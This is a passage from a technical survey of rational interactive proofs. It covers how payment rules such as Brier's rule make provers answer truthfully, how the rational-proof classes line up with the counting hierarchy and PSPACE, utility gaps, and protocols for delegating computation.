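The calculation works backward from the prover's last message, $m_2$. Given everything up to and including $m_2$, the expected payment is an average over the final coin tosses, which we can compute one binary digit at a time with a #P count. We then find the best $m_2$ by narrowing down the highest expected payment, as we did for payments without coin tosses, except that the NP questions now concern quantities that require counting. Finally, we treat the value of the best $m_2$ after each possible beginning as the payment and repeat the procedure for $m_1$.

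An average costs one level of the counting hierarchy, and so does a maximum, because PP contains NP. Each round therefore uses up two levels. Someone who can get answers from $\mathrm{CP}_{2k}$ can reconstruct the best messages of a $k$-round proof with polynomially many questions and read off the answer, which raises the total by at most one more level. Together with the previous result, this gives

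$$\mathrm{CP}_k \subseteq \mathrm{DRMA}[k] \subseteq \mathrm{CP}_{2k+1}.$$

Any problem in CH belongs to some fixed level and has a proof with that many rounds. Conversely, any problem with a constant-round proof belongs to some fixed level. If DRMA without a number stands for all the constant-round classes together, then DRMA = CH. (Slides for a talk by Azar and Micali give the tighter upper bound $\mathrm{CP}_{k+1}$, but their published proof establishes only $\mathrm{CP}_{2k+1}$.)

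### How the two hierarchies line up

The published bounds imply that a three-round proof can handle every problem in the third level of CH, and perhaps some as high as the seventh. Musatov and Potapov asked whether DRMA[k] equals $\mathrm{CP}_k$, and found a reason to doubt it.

We saw earlier that a polynomial-time calculation that calls on one-round rational proofs still needs only one round. They show that the same holds for $k$ rounds:

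$$\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{DRMA}[k]} = \mathrm{DRMA}[k].$$

The superscript means that the calculation on the left may ask for answers to problems in that class. As before, the prover sends its answers to all $l$ questions at once, now along with its opening message in each of the $l$ proofs. The two then conduct the proofs side by side, and the verifier pays

$$\frac{1}{2}R_1 + \frac{\Delta}{4}R_2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{8}R_3 + \dots + \frac{\Delta^{l-1}}{2^l}R_l + \frac{\Delta^l}{2^{l+1}}.$$

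Each payment is again too small to make a lie in an earlier answer worthwhile. The last term does not depend on the answers and guarantees a positive payment to a prover that follows the required format, while one that breaks the format gets nothing.

Nobody knows whether the levels of the counting hierarchy have this property. If PP had it, PP would contain the whole polynomial hierarchy, and whether it does is an open question. So a proof that DRMA[k] and $\mathrm{CP}_k$ are equal at every level would settle a long-standing problem.

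At the first level, DRMA[1] contains PP, and we saw earlier that one-round proofs with messages of about $\log n$ bits decide exactly the problems in PP. The two classes are therefore equal if and only if longer messages don't let one-round proofs decide more problems. Musatov and Potapov suggest looking for a problem that has a $k$-round rational proof but does not seem to belong to $\mathrm{CP}_k$, though they don't offer one.

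The two-level protocol also works when the inner question is any problem with a $k$-round rational proof, which gives

$$\mathrm{PP}^{\mathrm{DRMA}[k]} \subseteq \mathrm{DRMA}[k+1].$$

The corresponding statement for the counting hierarchy is an equality by definition, but nobody knows whether another round of a rational proof can do more than add one majority.

A long proof can also be cut into two shorter ones. Suppose the verifier stops a proof of $i+j$ rounds after $i$ rounds and gives the record of the conversation to a second prover. Musatov and Potapov have the second prover finish the proof and also report $E$, the amount that the first prover could expect to earn at the moment of the switch. The verifier pays the second prover

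$$\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{\Delta}{4}\left(1-(E-R)^2\right),$$

where $R$ is the payment that the original proof prescribes. As in Brier's rule, the squared error is smallest on average when $E$ is the true mean. If the verifier then pays $E$ to the first prover, the first prover's best messages are the same as in the uncut proof.

### Polynomially many rounds

When the number of rounds grows with the input, two levels of CH per round no longer add up to a fixed level. The rational prover's choices can still be computed in PSPACE, because a machine can go through all possible conversations one at a time, reusing the same memory. A proof with 100 rounds, in which each side sends 100 bits per round, has $2^{20000}$ possible conversations, but each takes 20,000 bits to store.

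The machine follows one conversation to its end, computes the payment, then steps back and tries the next. At each point where the prover would send a message, the machine keeps the highest value found so far. At each point where the verifier would toss coins, it keeps a running total. These records take a modest amount of memory for each round, although the whole calculation would take impractically long. In this way the machine can work out the prover's best message at any point and the answer that results. Every problem in RIP, the class with polynomially many rounds, therefore lies in PSPACE.

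The procedure also works if the verifier keeps some of its coin tosses secret. The machine then adds up the payments for all secret tosses that could have produced the messages so far. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) gives this recursion for classical proofs, with the chance of acceptance in place of the payment. It also shows that some deterministic prover does as well as any other prover. A random choice between messages can't do better on average than the best message, whether the prover is maximizing the chance of acceptance or the payment.

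The other half of RIP = PSPACE follows from paying the prover a dollar for an accepted classical proof, which already gives every problem in PSPACE a rational proof.

Azar notes that Christos Papadimitriou's "games against nature" set a precedent before IP = PSPACE was proved. In these games, a player and a coin-tossing opponent take turns setting the variables of a formula, and the player wants the formula to be true. Deciding whether the player has a good enough strategy is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. The rational prover is in a similar position, since it faces the verifier's random coin tosses rather than an opponent with its own aims.

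### Classical and rational proofs, round by round

With enough rounds, the two kinds of proof reach the same class, but with fewer rounds their classes are very different. In the rational column of the table, a round is a message from the prover followed by the verifier's coin tosses. Classical papers usually count each message as a round, but this doesn't change the classes for two or more rounds.

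| Number of rounds | Classical interactive proofs | Rational proofs with one prover |
|---|---|---|
| One | MA, which most theorists believe equals NP | DRMA[1], which contains the polynomial hierarchy and lies in $\mathrm{CP}_3$ |
| Two | AM, which lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | DRMA[2], which contains $\mathrm{CP}_2$ and lies in $\mathrm{CP}_5$ |
| A larger constant $k$ | Still AM | DRMA[k], which contains $\mathrm{CP}_k$ and lies in $\mathrm{CP}_{2k+1}$ |
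| All constants together | AM | CH |
| Polynomially many | PSPACE | PSPACE |

In classical interactive proofs, going from two rounds to any larger constant number adds no power. The two-round form is called AM, for Arthur–Merlin. The verifier sends random coin tosses, the prover replies, and the verifier decides. László Babai and Shlomo Moran proved that a longer conversation with a constant number of rounds can be shortened to this form by reversing the order of some messages.

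Suppose the prover sends a message of $m$ bits and the verifier then tosses coins to test it. To reverse the order, the verifier first sends many independent sets of coin tosses and requires one message that passes most of the tests. If the claim is false, then with enough tests the chance that any particular message passes is far below $2^{-m}$. There are only $2^m$ messages, so even a prover that has seen all the coins will probably find none that works. Each reversal puts two messages from the same side next to each other, so they can be merged. But the messages also get longer each time, so the method only works for a constant number of rounds. Goldwasser and Sipser had shown that a verifier with secret coins can switch to public ones by adding two rounds, so the collapse applies to secret coins too.

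The same reversal would ruin the counting protocol. Suppose the verifier reveals 100 test assignments before the prover reports its count, and 62 of them satisfy the formula. Under Brier's rule, the prover's best report is then the count closest to 62 percent of all assignments, whatever the true count is. More tests would usually bring this figure closer to the truth, but the prover would still have no reason to give the exact count. In a classical proof, the verifier can make the chance of a false proof so small that it no longer matters what the prover sees in advance, but a rational proof relies on the prover's uncertainty about the test to give it a reason to tell the truth.

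This explains why the classical argument does not carry over, but some other method might still shorten rational proofs. Musatov and Potapov show that if DRMA[k] equaled DRMA[k+1] for some $k$, the whole counting hierarchy would collapse to $\mathrm{CP}_{2k+1}$. Adding another majority to a problem in DRMA[k] would then never lead outside the class. Starting from $\mathrm{CP}_k$ and adding one majority at a time would therefore place every level of CH inside DRMA[k], which lies in $\mathrm{CP}_{2k+1}$. The rational classes would have to stop growing eventually, but nobody knows whether DRMA[k+1] would also equal DRMA[k+2].

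### Which differences are proved

DRMA = CH and RIP = PSPACE have been proved without assumptions, but the differences between classes in the table all depend on unproved conjectures. Every class there contains P and lies within PSPACE, so they would all be equal if P = PSPACE.

The advantage of rational proofs over classical ones at a constant number of rounds depends on the polynomial hierarchy not collapsing. For example, the verifier can use the two-entry price list to learn from one message whether a formula is unsatisfiable. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved that if unsatisfiability had a classical proof with any constant number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Few theorists expect a collapse, so most would accept that payment helps here.

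The claim that additional rounds keep making rational proofs more powerful depends on the counting hierarchy (CH) not collapsing. Azar and Micali's slides give an analogy for each possibility. If CH behaves like the polynomial hierarchy, with majorities in place of "there is" and "for all", it should not collapse. But CH is also the class of problems with constant-round rational proofs, and constant-round classical proofs do collapse. *Modifications of Quantum Computation and Adaptive Queries to PP* (2025) still assumes that CH does not collapse for one of its conclusions.

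The same assumption, that CH doesn't collapse, would also separate a constant number of rounds from polynomially many. PSPACE has "complete" problems, to which every other problem in PSPACE can be translated in polynomial time. If CH equaled PSPACE, one of these complete problems would belong to some fixed level of CH. Every other problem in CH could be translated to it, so CH would collapse to that level. So if CH doesn't collapse, it must be smaller than PSPACE, and some problems that have rational proofs with polynomially many rounds have none with a constant number.

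Recent progress on a related conjecture does not remove these assumptions. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP. It means that the permanent, a sum of products computed from a square table of numbers, cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that software had checked Anthropic's proof but, according to the company's documentation, no mathematician had. Even if both proofs are correct, they cover only calculations built from additions and multiplications. An ordinary computer can also manipulate the individual digits of numbers, so whether P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, remains open.

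## How much a wrong answer costs the prover

The results so far assume a prover that cares about losses as small as $5 \times 10^{-181}$ dollars. A real service provider would not notice such a loss and would also have to pay for the computing. Whether the verifier can rely on a less sensitive prover depends on how much a wrong answer costs the prover.

### Harmless lies and harmful ones

Five of the eight assignments satisfy the small formula from earlier. The verifier asks the prover for this count to decide whether it is more than half. If the prover falsely reports six, the verifier still answers "yes", but a false report of four makes it answer "no". Under Brier's rule, either lie costs the prover 0.03125 dollars.

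The designer of a protocol can require that every lie be expensive for the prover, or only the harmful ones. Azar makes the stronger requirement, that a prover departing from the prescribed strategy in any way must lose more than $1000 on average. Chen and colleagues consider this too strong, and note that even Azar and Micali's protocol fails to meet it. A protocol can fail just because two answers are equally good. For example, one of Azar's protocols pays the prover for an assignment that satisfies as many parts of a formula as possible. If several assignments tie for best, a prover that sends a different one from the one prescribed loses nothing.

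Chen and colleagues therefore count only the loss of a prover that leads the verifier to a wrong answer, and they call this loss the utility gap. For payments between 0 and 1, *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* gives the condition as

$$u(s^*) - u(s) > \frac{1}{\gamma(n)}.$$

Here $u$ is the expected payment, $s^*$ is a best strategy, $s$ is any strategy that ends in a wrong answer, and $n$ is the input length. The condition must hold for every input of length $n$. That paper gives $\gamma(n)$ as the gap, so a larger $\gamma(n)$ means a smaller loss. Other papers give the loss itself, which is easier to follow.

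The size of the prover's loss from a wrong answer means little unless the verifier's budget is fixed. Doubling every payment doubles the loss, but it also doubles the budget the verifier needs.

### From fifty cents to almost nothing

In the counting protocol, the smallest lie changes the count by one. The reported fraction is then off by $1/2^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables, and the prover loses $2/4^n$ dollars out of a budget of two dollars. To make this lie cost a whole dollar, the verifier has to multiply all payments by $4^n/2$. This raises the budget to $4^n$ dollars, which is 64 dollars for three variables, about a million for ten and about a trillion for twenty. An honest prover can expect to collect at least three-quarters of this budget.

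Chen and colleagues distinguish three sizes of gap. A constant gap does not shrink as the input grows. A polynomial gap, which they also call noticeable, stays above $1/n^k$ for some fixed $k$. An exponentially small gap may fall as low as $1/2^{n^k}$. Every rational proof has a gap at least this large. This follows from counting digits and coin tosses, the same argument used to find a suitable $\Delta$ for nested majorities.

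| What the prover reports | Smallest loss from a wrong report, per dollar of budget | The same for $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| A satisfying assignment, or "unsatisfiable" | 1/2 | 50 cents |
| How many of $n$ given bits are 1 | $1/n^2$ | 0.01 cents |
| Whether more than half of the assignments of $n$ variables satisfy a formula (one bit, ties aside) | $2/2^n$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ dollars |
| How many of those assignments satisfy it | $1/4^n$ | $6 \times 10^{-61}$ dollars |

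The first row is the price list of one dollar and fifty cents. The second is a small version of the counting protocol, in which the verifier has a list of $n$ bits, asks how many are 1, and tests one bit at random. Azar uses the protocol for verifiers that don't have time to read the whole list, though any ordinary computer could count the bits itself. He multiplies the payments by $1000n^2$, so that even the smallest miscount costs $2000. For a list of 100 bits, the budget is then $20 million. Theorists regard a polynomial budget as affordable in principle, but it can still be absurdly large for the task.

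### What remains when the gap must be noticeable

One round was enough for counting problems, and through them for the whole polynomial hierarchy, as long as the prover's loss for lying could be exponentially small. Azar's thesis, which presents work he and Micali published in 2013, determines what one round can do when the budget is polynomial and lying loses the prover at least $1000. Both of his theorems allow the prover's message to be polynomially long.

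- If the verifier works in logarithmic time, the proofs cover exactly the problems in P with parallel NP queries.
- If the verifier works in polynomial time, they cover exactly the problems in P with parallel MA queries.

A machine with parallel NP queries runs in polynomial time and can send NP questions to an oracle, a black box that answers them correctly. It must submit all its queries before it receives any answer. A clique is a group in which everyone knows everyone else, and the machine can decide whether the largest clique in a network has an odd number of members by querying, for each size $k$, whether a clique of $k$ people exists. MA is the class of problems with one-round classical proofs, in which the verifier tosses coins to check a single message. If MA equals NP, as most theorists believe, the two classes in the list coincide, and the verifier gains nothing from the extra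 time.

The proof that one round can do no more than this also shows how a noticeable gap reveals the right answer. Suppose all expected payments are whole dollars between 0 and $B$, where $B$ is polynomial. For each amount $i$ and each of the two possible answers $c$, someone without a prover can ask whether some message leads to answer $c$ and earns at least $i$ dollars on average. There are only $2(B+1)$ such questions, and none depends on the answer to another. The highest amount that gets a "yes" is what the best message earns on average. No message that leads to the wrong answer earns within $1000 of that amount, so only the right answer gets a "yes" there.

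The message is the certificate for such a question. A logarithmic-time verifier tosses so few coins that one can compute the average exactly by checking every outcome, so these are NP questions. When the verifier tosses polynomially many coins, one can only estimate the average from a random sample, so these are MA questions. With an exponential budget, there would be exponentially many questions to ask, so the method would fail.

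Both classes lie within the polynomial hierarchy, so by Toda's theorem, a one-round proof of counts with a noticeable gap would make the hierarchy collapse. Azar concludes that, under standard assumptions, rational proofs for #P need an exponential budget. Replacing Brier's rule with another payment rule is therefore unlikely to fix the tiny penalty in the counting protocol.

A larger constant number of rounds does not lead outside the polynomial hierarchy either, as Azar remarks. He leaves open whether such proofs with a polynomial budget cover the hierarchy. For nested majorities, the verifier's coins choose the next question, so the prover can't steer the conversation toward questions that pay better. It is unclear how to do the same for questions that switch between "there is" and "for all". (With several provers who cannot talk to each other, even a constant gap allows proofs of problems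 beyond PSPACE, as Chen and colleagues show on the assumption that PSPACE and NEXP differ.)

### A larger gap for fewer questions

*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* establishes a trade-off between the size of the gap and the difficulty of the problem, for gaps between constant and polynomial. Its verifier can read the whole input, but its memory and number of coin tosses are logarithmic in the input's length. With such a verifier, a problem has a one-round proof with a gap of $1/\gamma$ exactly when a polynomial-time machine can solve it with $\gamma$ parallel NP queries, up to constant factors.

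In the proof built from the queries, the verifier works out the $\gamma$ questions itself. The prover sends its answers to all of them in one message, together with the final answer. The verifier values each answer using the one-dollar and fifty-cent prices and pays the prover the average. If the final answer does not follow from the others, the verifier imposes a penalty instead. A prover that wants the verifier to believe a wrong final answer must therefore lie about at least one question, which costs it fifty cents divided by $\gamma$. (The low-memory verifier may accept a false certificate with probability up to one-third, so lying to it may cost as little as a third of that.) No answer affects which other questions are asked, so the verifier need not shrink the later payments as it did when one question depended on another.

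Deciding whether one formula is satisfiable and a second is not takes two questions, and a lie then costs the prover 25 cents. Deciding whether the largest clique in a network of 1000 people has an odd number of members takes up to 1000 questions, and a lie may cost only a twentieth of a cent.

The reverse direction resembles the search through dollar amounts. Someone without a prover divides the range from 0 to 1 into $2\gamma$ equal intervals. For each interval, they ask whether any message has an expected payment in it, and whether any such message gives the answer "yes". The intervals are narrower than the gap, so all the messages with expected payments in the highest interval that contains any give the right answer.

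### Why even a large gap is not soundness

The utility gap compares a true and a false answer to the same input. A classical proof instead needs a gap between different inputs, because its verifier only accepts or rejects. The verifier must be more likely to accept any input for which the claim is true than any input for which it is false. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* shows that a rational proof yields a classical one if the best expected payment on every "yes" input exceeds the best on every "no" input by a noticeable amount. The verifier replaces the payment with a lottery, accepts if the prover wins, and repeats this until errors are rare.

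The price list meets this condition for the claim that a formula is satisfiable, since the prover can earn a dollar if the claim is true and at most fifty cents if it is false. For the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable, the two amounts are reversed, so the conversion fails. This failure is expected if there are no short classical proofs of unsatisfiability.

The counting protocol doesn't meet the condition for majority questions. An honest prover expects $1.53125 whether five or three of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, though the right answer is "yes" for five and "no" for three.

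### A prover that does no work

So far, computing has cost the prover nothing. Azar supposes instead that each step costs it a dollar. If computing the right answer takes $n^c$ steps, a prover that always answers 0 saves $n^c$ dollars, so the difference in payment between a right answer and a wrong one must be more than $n^c$ dollars.

In the counting protocol, the best default answer is one half. A prover that always reports that half of the assignments satisfy the formula earns $2 - 2(1/2)^2 = 1.5$ dollars whether the test assignment satisfies it or not. It never looks at the formula and takes no risk. An honest prover can expect

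$$2 - 2p(1-p) = 1.5 + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $p$ is the true fraction. Honest work therefore pays only if it costs less than $2(p-1/2)^2$ dollars. For $p = 0.625$, that is 0.03125 dollars, or about three cents. Even if all assignments satisfy the formula, or none do, the work is worth only fifty cents.

The prover also has to decide whether to work before it knows $p$. Perhaps it has seen similar formulas and expects a fraction of about $\mu$. If it does no work, its best report is $\mu$, and finding the true value would raise its payment by

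$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p-\mu)^2\right]$$

on average, which is twice the variance of $p$ as the prover sees it. The reward for working thus depends on how uncertain the prover was at the start, however hard the computation.

A prover may find it even more tempting to do a little work. With 300 variables and $p = 0.625$, it can test 100 random assignments and report the fraction that satisfy the formula. Its expected loss compared with an exact count is $2p(1-p)/100$, which is less than half a cent. No known method could find the exact count for anywhere near that amount. The verifier would receive a number that is close but almost certainly wrong, and it could have found an equally good one by testing 100 random assignments itself.

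The obvious remedy is to multiply all payments by some factor $M$, and Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, work out how large it must be. Let $C$ be the cost of the honest computation and $\Delta$ the utility gap before the increase. A prover that gives a wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ loses at least $M\epsilon\Delta$ and saves at most $C$. Cheating is therefore certain not to pay if

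$$\epsilon > \frac{C}{M\Delta}.$$

For the list of 100 bits, $\Delta$ is 0.0002 dollars. If reading a bit costs one cent, the honest computation costs a dollar, and the factor $M$ must be over 5000 to deter a prover that is always wrong. To deter one that is wrong one time in a hundred, the verifier needs an $M$ of 500,000 and a budget of a million dollars. These figures assume the worst case, in which the cheat saves the whole cost of the computation and makes only the errors that reduce its payment least. The factor stays polynomial when the gap is noticeable, but grows exponentially with the gap of the #P protocol.

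### Many cheap answers instead of one good one

No factor is large enough if the prover can choose among many jobs. Campanelli and Gennaro have in mind volunteer computing, in which people lend their computers to a project with a huge number of small tasks. In the time an honest prover takes to count the ones in a list of $n$ bits, another prover can submit guesses for $n$ different lists.

In their example, the second prover reports a random number between 0 and $n$. Its average payment is

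$$2 - \frac{2n+1}{3n},$$

whatever the true count. For 100 bits this is $1.33. An honest answer earns at most $2, so the guesser is ahead after two lists. By the time the honest prover has finished one, the guesser has earned about $133. A prover that reports 50 every time would do better still, with a guaranteed $150. Raising the payments doesn't help, because it raises the income of honest and dishonest provers by the same factor.

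The underlying problem is that a worthless answer pays most of what a true one does. The verifier could subtract $1.50 from every payment, so that a prover that always reports one half would earn nothing. But some payments would then be negative, and the verifier would need a way to collect money from the prover. With $p = 0.625$, even an honest prover would owe money in three plays out of eight on average.

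The objection applies only when there are more jobs than the prover can do honestly. A verifier with a single job need not worry about it, unless the prover can take jobs elsewhere in the meantime.

### Pay in proportion to work

Campanelli and Gennaro propose a stricter definition. Let $C$ and $R$ be the honest prover's cost and expected payment for one job, and $\tilde C$ and $\tilde R$ those of some other prover. A rational proof is "$\epsilon$-sequentially composable" if, for any series of jobs $x_1, \dots, x_k$,

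$$\sum_i \tilde C(x_i) \le C \quad\text{implies}\quad \sum_i \tilde R(x_i) \le R + \epsilon.$$

A prover that does no more work on the whole series than an honest prover does on one job can earn at most $\epsilon$ more than the honest prover earns on that job. The jobs come from a known probability distribution, because a prover might already have the right answer stored for any particular input.

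A protocol meets this definition if a prover that does some fraction of the full work never earns more than a tiny amount above that fraction of the full payment. A prover that does a tenth of the work on each of ten jobs then earns about as much as one that does a single job properly. The counting protocol falls far short of this, because a prover that does no work still earns at least three-quarters of what an honest one does.

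Proportional pay also requires that there be no shortcuts to the right answer. Campanelli and Gennaro concede that this is difficult, perhaps impossible, to formalize in general. They adopt the "unique inner state assumption" from earlier work on outsourced computing. Under this assumption, a prover that does a fraction $\lambda$ of the full work on random inputs gets the right answer with probability only about $\lambda$. It can't do noticeably better than doing the whole computation on some inputs and guessing at the rest. The assumption excludes provers that reuse work from one input on the next. It also suits only functions with long outputs, since anyone can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly half the time.

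A simple protocol qualifies under this assumption. The verifier gives the prover $m$ jobs, recomputes one of them at random, and pays for the batch only if the prover's answer to that job is right. A prover that does a fraction $\lambda$ of the work is paid with probability about $\lambda$. The verifier still does $1/m$ of the computing, so it saves effort only when it has many jobs.

Another protocol, by Azar and Micali, works for a computation laid out as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. The prover writes the result of every gate in a memory that it can't change afterward. The verifier picks a gate at random and pays a fixed sum if the gate's result fits its inputs. A prover that writes down only half the results is paid at most half the time. Campanelli and Gennaro show that this protocol qualifies if the prover's expense comes from writing. If writing is free and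 computing is expensive, the prover can fill the gaps with guesses, and the proof needs a further assumption about how often the guesses succeed.

Their own protocol needs no such memory. The prover sends the circuit's output and the two values that went into the last gate. The verifier checks that gate, picks one of the two values at random and asks the prover for the two values that went into it. They repeat this until they reach the original input, which the verifier can look up. If the output is wrong but the gate passes the check, at least one of the two values must be wrong too, so at each gate the verifier has at least an even chance of following the error. In a circuit with $d$ layers, it catches a false output with probability at least $2^{-d}$. An honest prover always receives a fixed payment, whereas in the counting protocol its payment depends on chance.

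For ten layers, $2^{-d}$ is about one in a thousand, so the verifier has to repeat the questioning. Without further restrictions, the proof that pay is proportional to work requires about 7000 repetitions for a circuit with ten layers and 1000 gates, so the verifier would do less work by running the computation itself.

Campanelli and Gennaro reduce this number with two restrictions. First, the prover must decide which gates to compute before the questions begin, because otherwise it could wait to see which path the verifier takes and work only on that part of the circuit. The verifier might enforce this by insisting on immediate replies. Second, the circuit must be "regular", with its gates in layers and two different gates feeding each gate. A cheating prover then does best to compute whole layers, starting from the input.

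One regular circuit computes a single output of the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for breaking a signal into its frequencies. Half of its gates are in the first layer, a quarter in the second, and so on. A prover that computes only the first layer does half the work and escapes detection at most half the time. If it computes the first two layers, both figures rise to three-quarters. Pay stays roughly proportional to work, and the number of repetitions doesn't have to grow with the input. Campanelli and Gennaro suspect that the restriction to provers who plan ahead is an artifact of their proof, but they leave open whether it can be lifted and whether a similar protocol exists for circuits that are not regular.

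## Fast verifiers and provers of limited power

A verifier could do most of the work that people send to servers, such as computing a fast Fourier transform, if it had more time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, mention volunteers whose home computers search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and a sensor too weak to check the digital signature on an access card. A verifier with time to run the computation itself doesn't need a prover. Delegation is useful only if checking takes far less work than the task and an honest prover can do its part in polynomial time.

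### The cost of reading the input

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's classical interactive proof has both a fast verifier and a prover of limited power for problems in the class NC. Polynomially many processors working in parallel can solve these problems in polylogarithmic time, meaning time below some fixed power of $\log n$. The verifier's running time is $n$ multiplied by a polylogarithmic factor. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can make the verifier accept a false claim at most half the time.

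The protocol treats the computation as a circuit with many layers and encodes the values in each layer as a polynomial. A check much like the classical proof of a count reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about a single random point on the polynomial for the layer below. At the bottom, the verifier spends most of its time computing the last value itself, as a weighted sum of all $n$ input bits. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the verifier could look up this value, it would need only polylogarithmic time.

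In general, a classical verifier can't get by with reading only a small part of its input. Suppose it wants to know whether a million random bits contain an odd number of ones, and it reads only 100 of them. A dishonest prover can pick one bit at random, pretend it has the opposite value, and behave exactly as an honest prover would on the altered input. The verifier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reading that bit. If it doesn't, it is as likely to accept the wrong answer as the right one.

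A payment can discourage this lie even though the verifier rarely notices it. In the small version of the counting protocol, the verifier tests one of $n$ bits and pays by Brier's rule. A prover that pretends one bit is different loses $2/n^2$ dollars on average.

### Counting the true inputs of a gate

Azar builds on that small protocol to evaluate whole circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a fixed number of its inputs are 1, so it can compute a majority vote, "and" (all the inputs) or "or" (at least one). The class TC0 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits with a constant number of layers of threshold gates can solve. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* mentions integer division as one of them.

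For example, a circuit with two layers can decide a two-party election with 101 districts of 1001 voters each, in which the party that wins the most districts wins overall.

1. The prover reports that the first party won 60 districts. The verifier concludes that it won the election.
2. The verifier picks a district at random, and the prover reports that the first party got 480 votes there. The verifier concludes that it lost this district.
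3. The verifier picks one of the district's 1001 ballots at random and reads it.
4. The verifier pays for the report of 480 by Brier's rule, with the ballot as the outcome. It adds a much smaller payment for the report of 60, with the district's result as the outcome.

This protocol is the one for a majority of majorities, with counts in place of single bits. A false vote count loses the prover at least $2/1001^2$ dollars, about two millionths of a dollar. The payment for the number of districts can vary by up to two dollars, so the verifier divides it by two million. A lie about the district's result can then gain the prover at most a millionth of a dollar, which is less than the lie loses. The smallest lie about the number of districts now costs the prover about $10^{-10}$ dollars. For an election with about 100,000 ballots, the verifier would need a budget of some 200 million dollars to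 raise that loss to one cent.

If no gate has more than $m$ inputs, each layer divides the smallest loss by roughly $m^2$, so a circuit with $d$ layers has a gap of about $1/m^{2d}$. The gap is one over a polynomial in $n$ if $d$ is constant and $m$ is polynomial in $n$. In the counting hierarchy, $d$ is also constant, but each majority is over exponentially many branches, so the gap is exponentially small.

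The verifier reads only one input bit, but it has to find that bit without writing out the circuit. Azar therefore requires circuits in which the verifier can identify any given input of any gate in logarithmic time. The verifier also has to compare and add numbers with about $\log n$ digits. Brier's rule also requires squaring, which takes slightly too long, so the verifier uses the version of the rule that draws a random outcome from the prover's own forecast. Each round then takes time proportional to $\log n$.

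Azar proves that TC0 is also the limit for such proofs when the verifier runs in logarithmic time, the messages have logarithmic length, the number of rounds is constant and the budget is polynomial. When messages have about $\log n$ bits, only polynomially many conversations are possible, so a constant-depth threshold circuit can work out the prover's best messages, again starting from the last one.

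Azar remarks that the protocol also works when the depth $d$ grows with the input, and he compares its verification time of about $d \log n$ favorably with that of Goldwasser and colleagues. But the budget then grows like $n^{O(d)}$, which is no longer polynomial. His protocol in which the prover writes down the result of every gate avoids this problem. It covers all of P in one round, and a prover that gives a wrong answer loses its payment with probability at least one over the number of gates. But the prover's message is as long as the computation.

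### Paying for the last sum

Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald found in 2016 that payment could also remove the slow step from the classical proof for NC. Their verifier runs the classical protocol down to the input. Then it asks the prover for the weighted sum of the input bits and pays for the answer, a procedure they call a rational sumcheck.

The classical protocol uses arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, which complicates the payment. Suppose $p = 7$ and the verifier wants the sum of 3, 5 and 1, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. The prover sends the ordinary sum, 9, and the verifier works out the remainder. The verifier then picks one of the three numbers at random, say 5, and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 5/7. Averaged over the three numbers, the chance of heads is 9/21. The verifier treats the reported sum as a forecast of this chance and pays by Brier's rule, so an error of one in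 the sum costs the prover $2/21^2$ dollars, or about half a cent. The remainder alone does not determine the forecast, because the sums 2, 9 and 16 all leave a remainder of 2 but give different chances of heads.

The verifier pays nothing if any classical check fails. If a prover claims a wrong answer and then reports the true sum, it passes these checks with probability at most $s$, the classical chance of error. Otherwise it must report a false sum and lose at least the utility gap $\Delta$ of the sumcheck. Its expected loss is therefore at least $(1-s)\Delta$. This argument requires the verifier to choose the random point independently of the prover's messages. If the prover could influence the choice, it might steer the verifier toward a sum that pays better.

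The result is a rational proof for NC with a noticeable gap and a polylogarithmic-time verifier. But changing the last step removes the classical guarantee. A prover willing to take the small loss can defend a false claim through every layer and then report a sum consistent with it, and the verifier will accept with certainty.

### Hiding the questions from a bounded prover

These proofs still need several rounds, because the prover must not see a question before it has answered the previous ones. The verifier can send all the questions at once if it encrypts them, as long as the prover lacks the computing power to break the encryption. Theorists call a proof that is secure only against such provers an "argument". Guo and his co-authors introduced rational arguments in 2014, with a one-round protocol for NC1, the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. The verifier again runs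 in polylogarithmic time.

They rely on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which one. In a circuit of logarithmic depth where each gate has two inputs, there are only polynomially many paths from the output to the input, so the prover can prepare a table of its replies for every path. The verifier then privately looks up the replies for the path it has chosen.

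Encryption makes exact incentives impossible, because a prover could guess the key and use what it learns to earn slightly more than an honest prover. The definition of a rational argument therefore allows a negligible gain. It also requires that any prover that gives wrong answers noticeably often lose a noticeable amount. The counting protocol for 300 variables would not qualify, because a wrong count may cost the prover only $5 \times 10^{-181}$ dollars. The chance of guessing a 128-bit key is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, which is a vastly larger number.

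Kalai, Raz and Rothblum constructed a classical one-round argument for every problem in P, in which reading the input was again the slow step. Replacing that step with the rational sumcheck later extended one-round rational arguments to all of P and cut the verifier's time from nearly linear to polylogarithmic. This construction needs fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data that it cannot read, and the encryption must withstand attackers with more than polynomial time. In *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro try to bring rational arguments closer to real applications.

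### Finding one bad step

Rational proofs can also work without circuits. *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2017) starts from an ordinary program that runs for $T$ steps and uses $S$ bits of memory. A snapshot of the machine running it records the machine's memory and its current position in the program and input.

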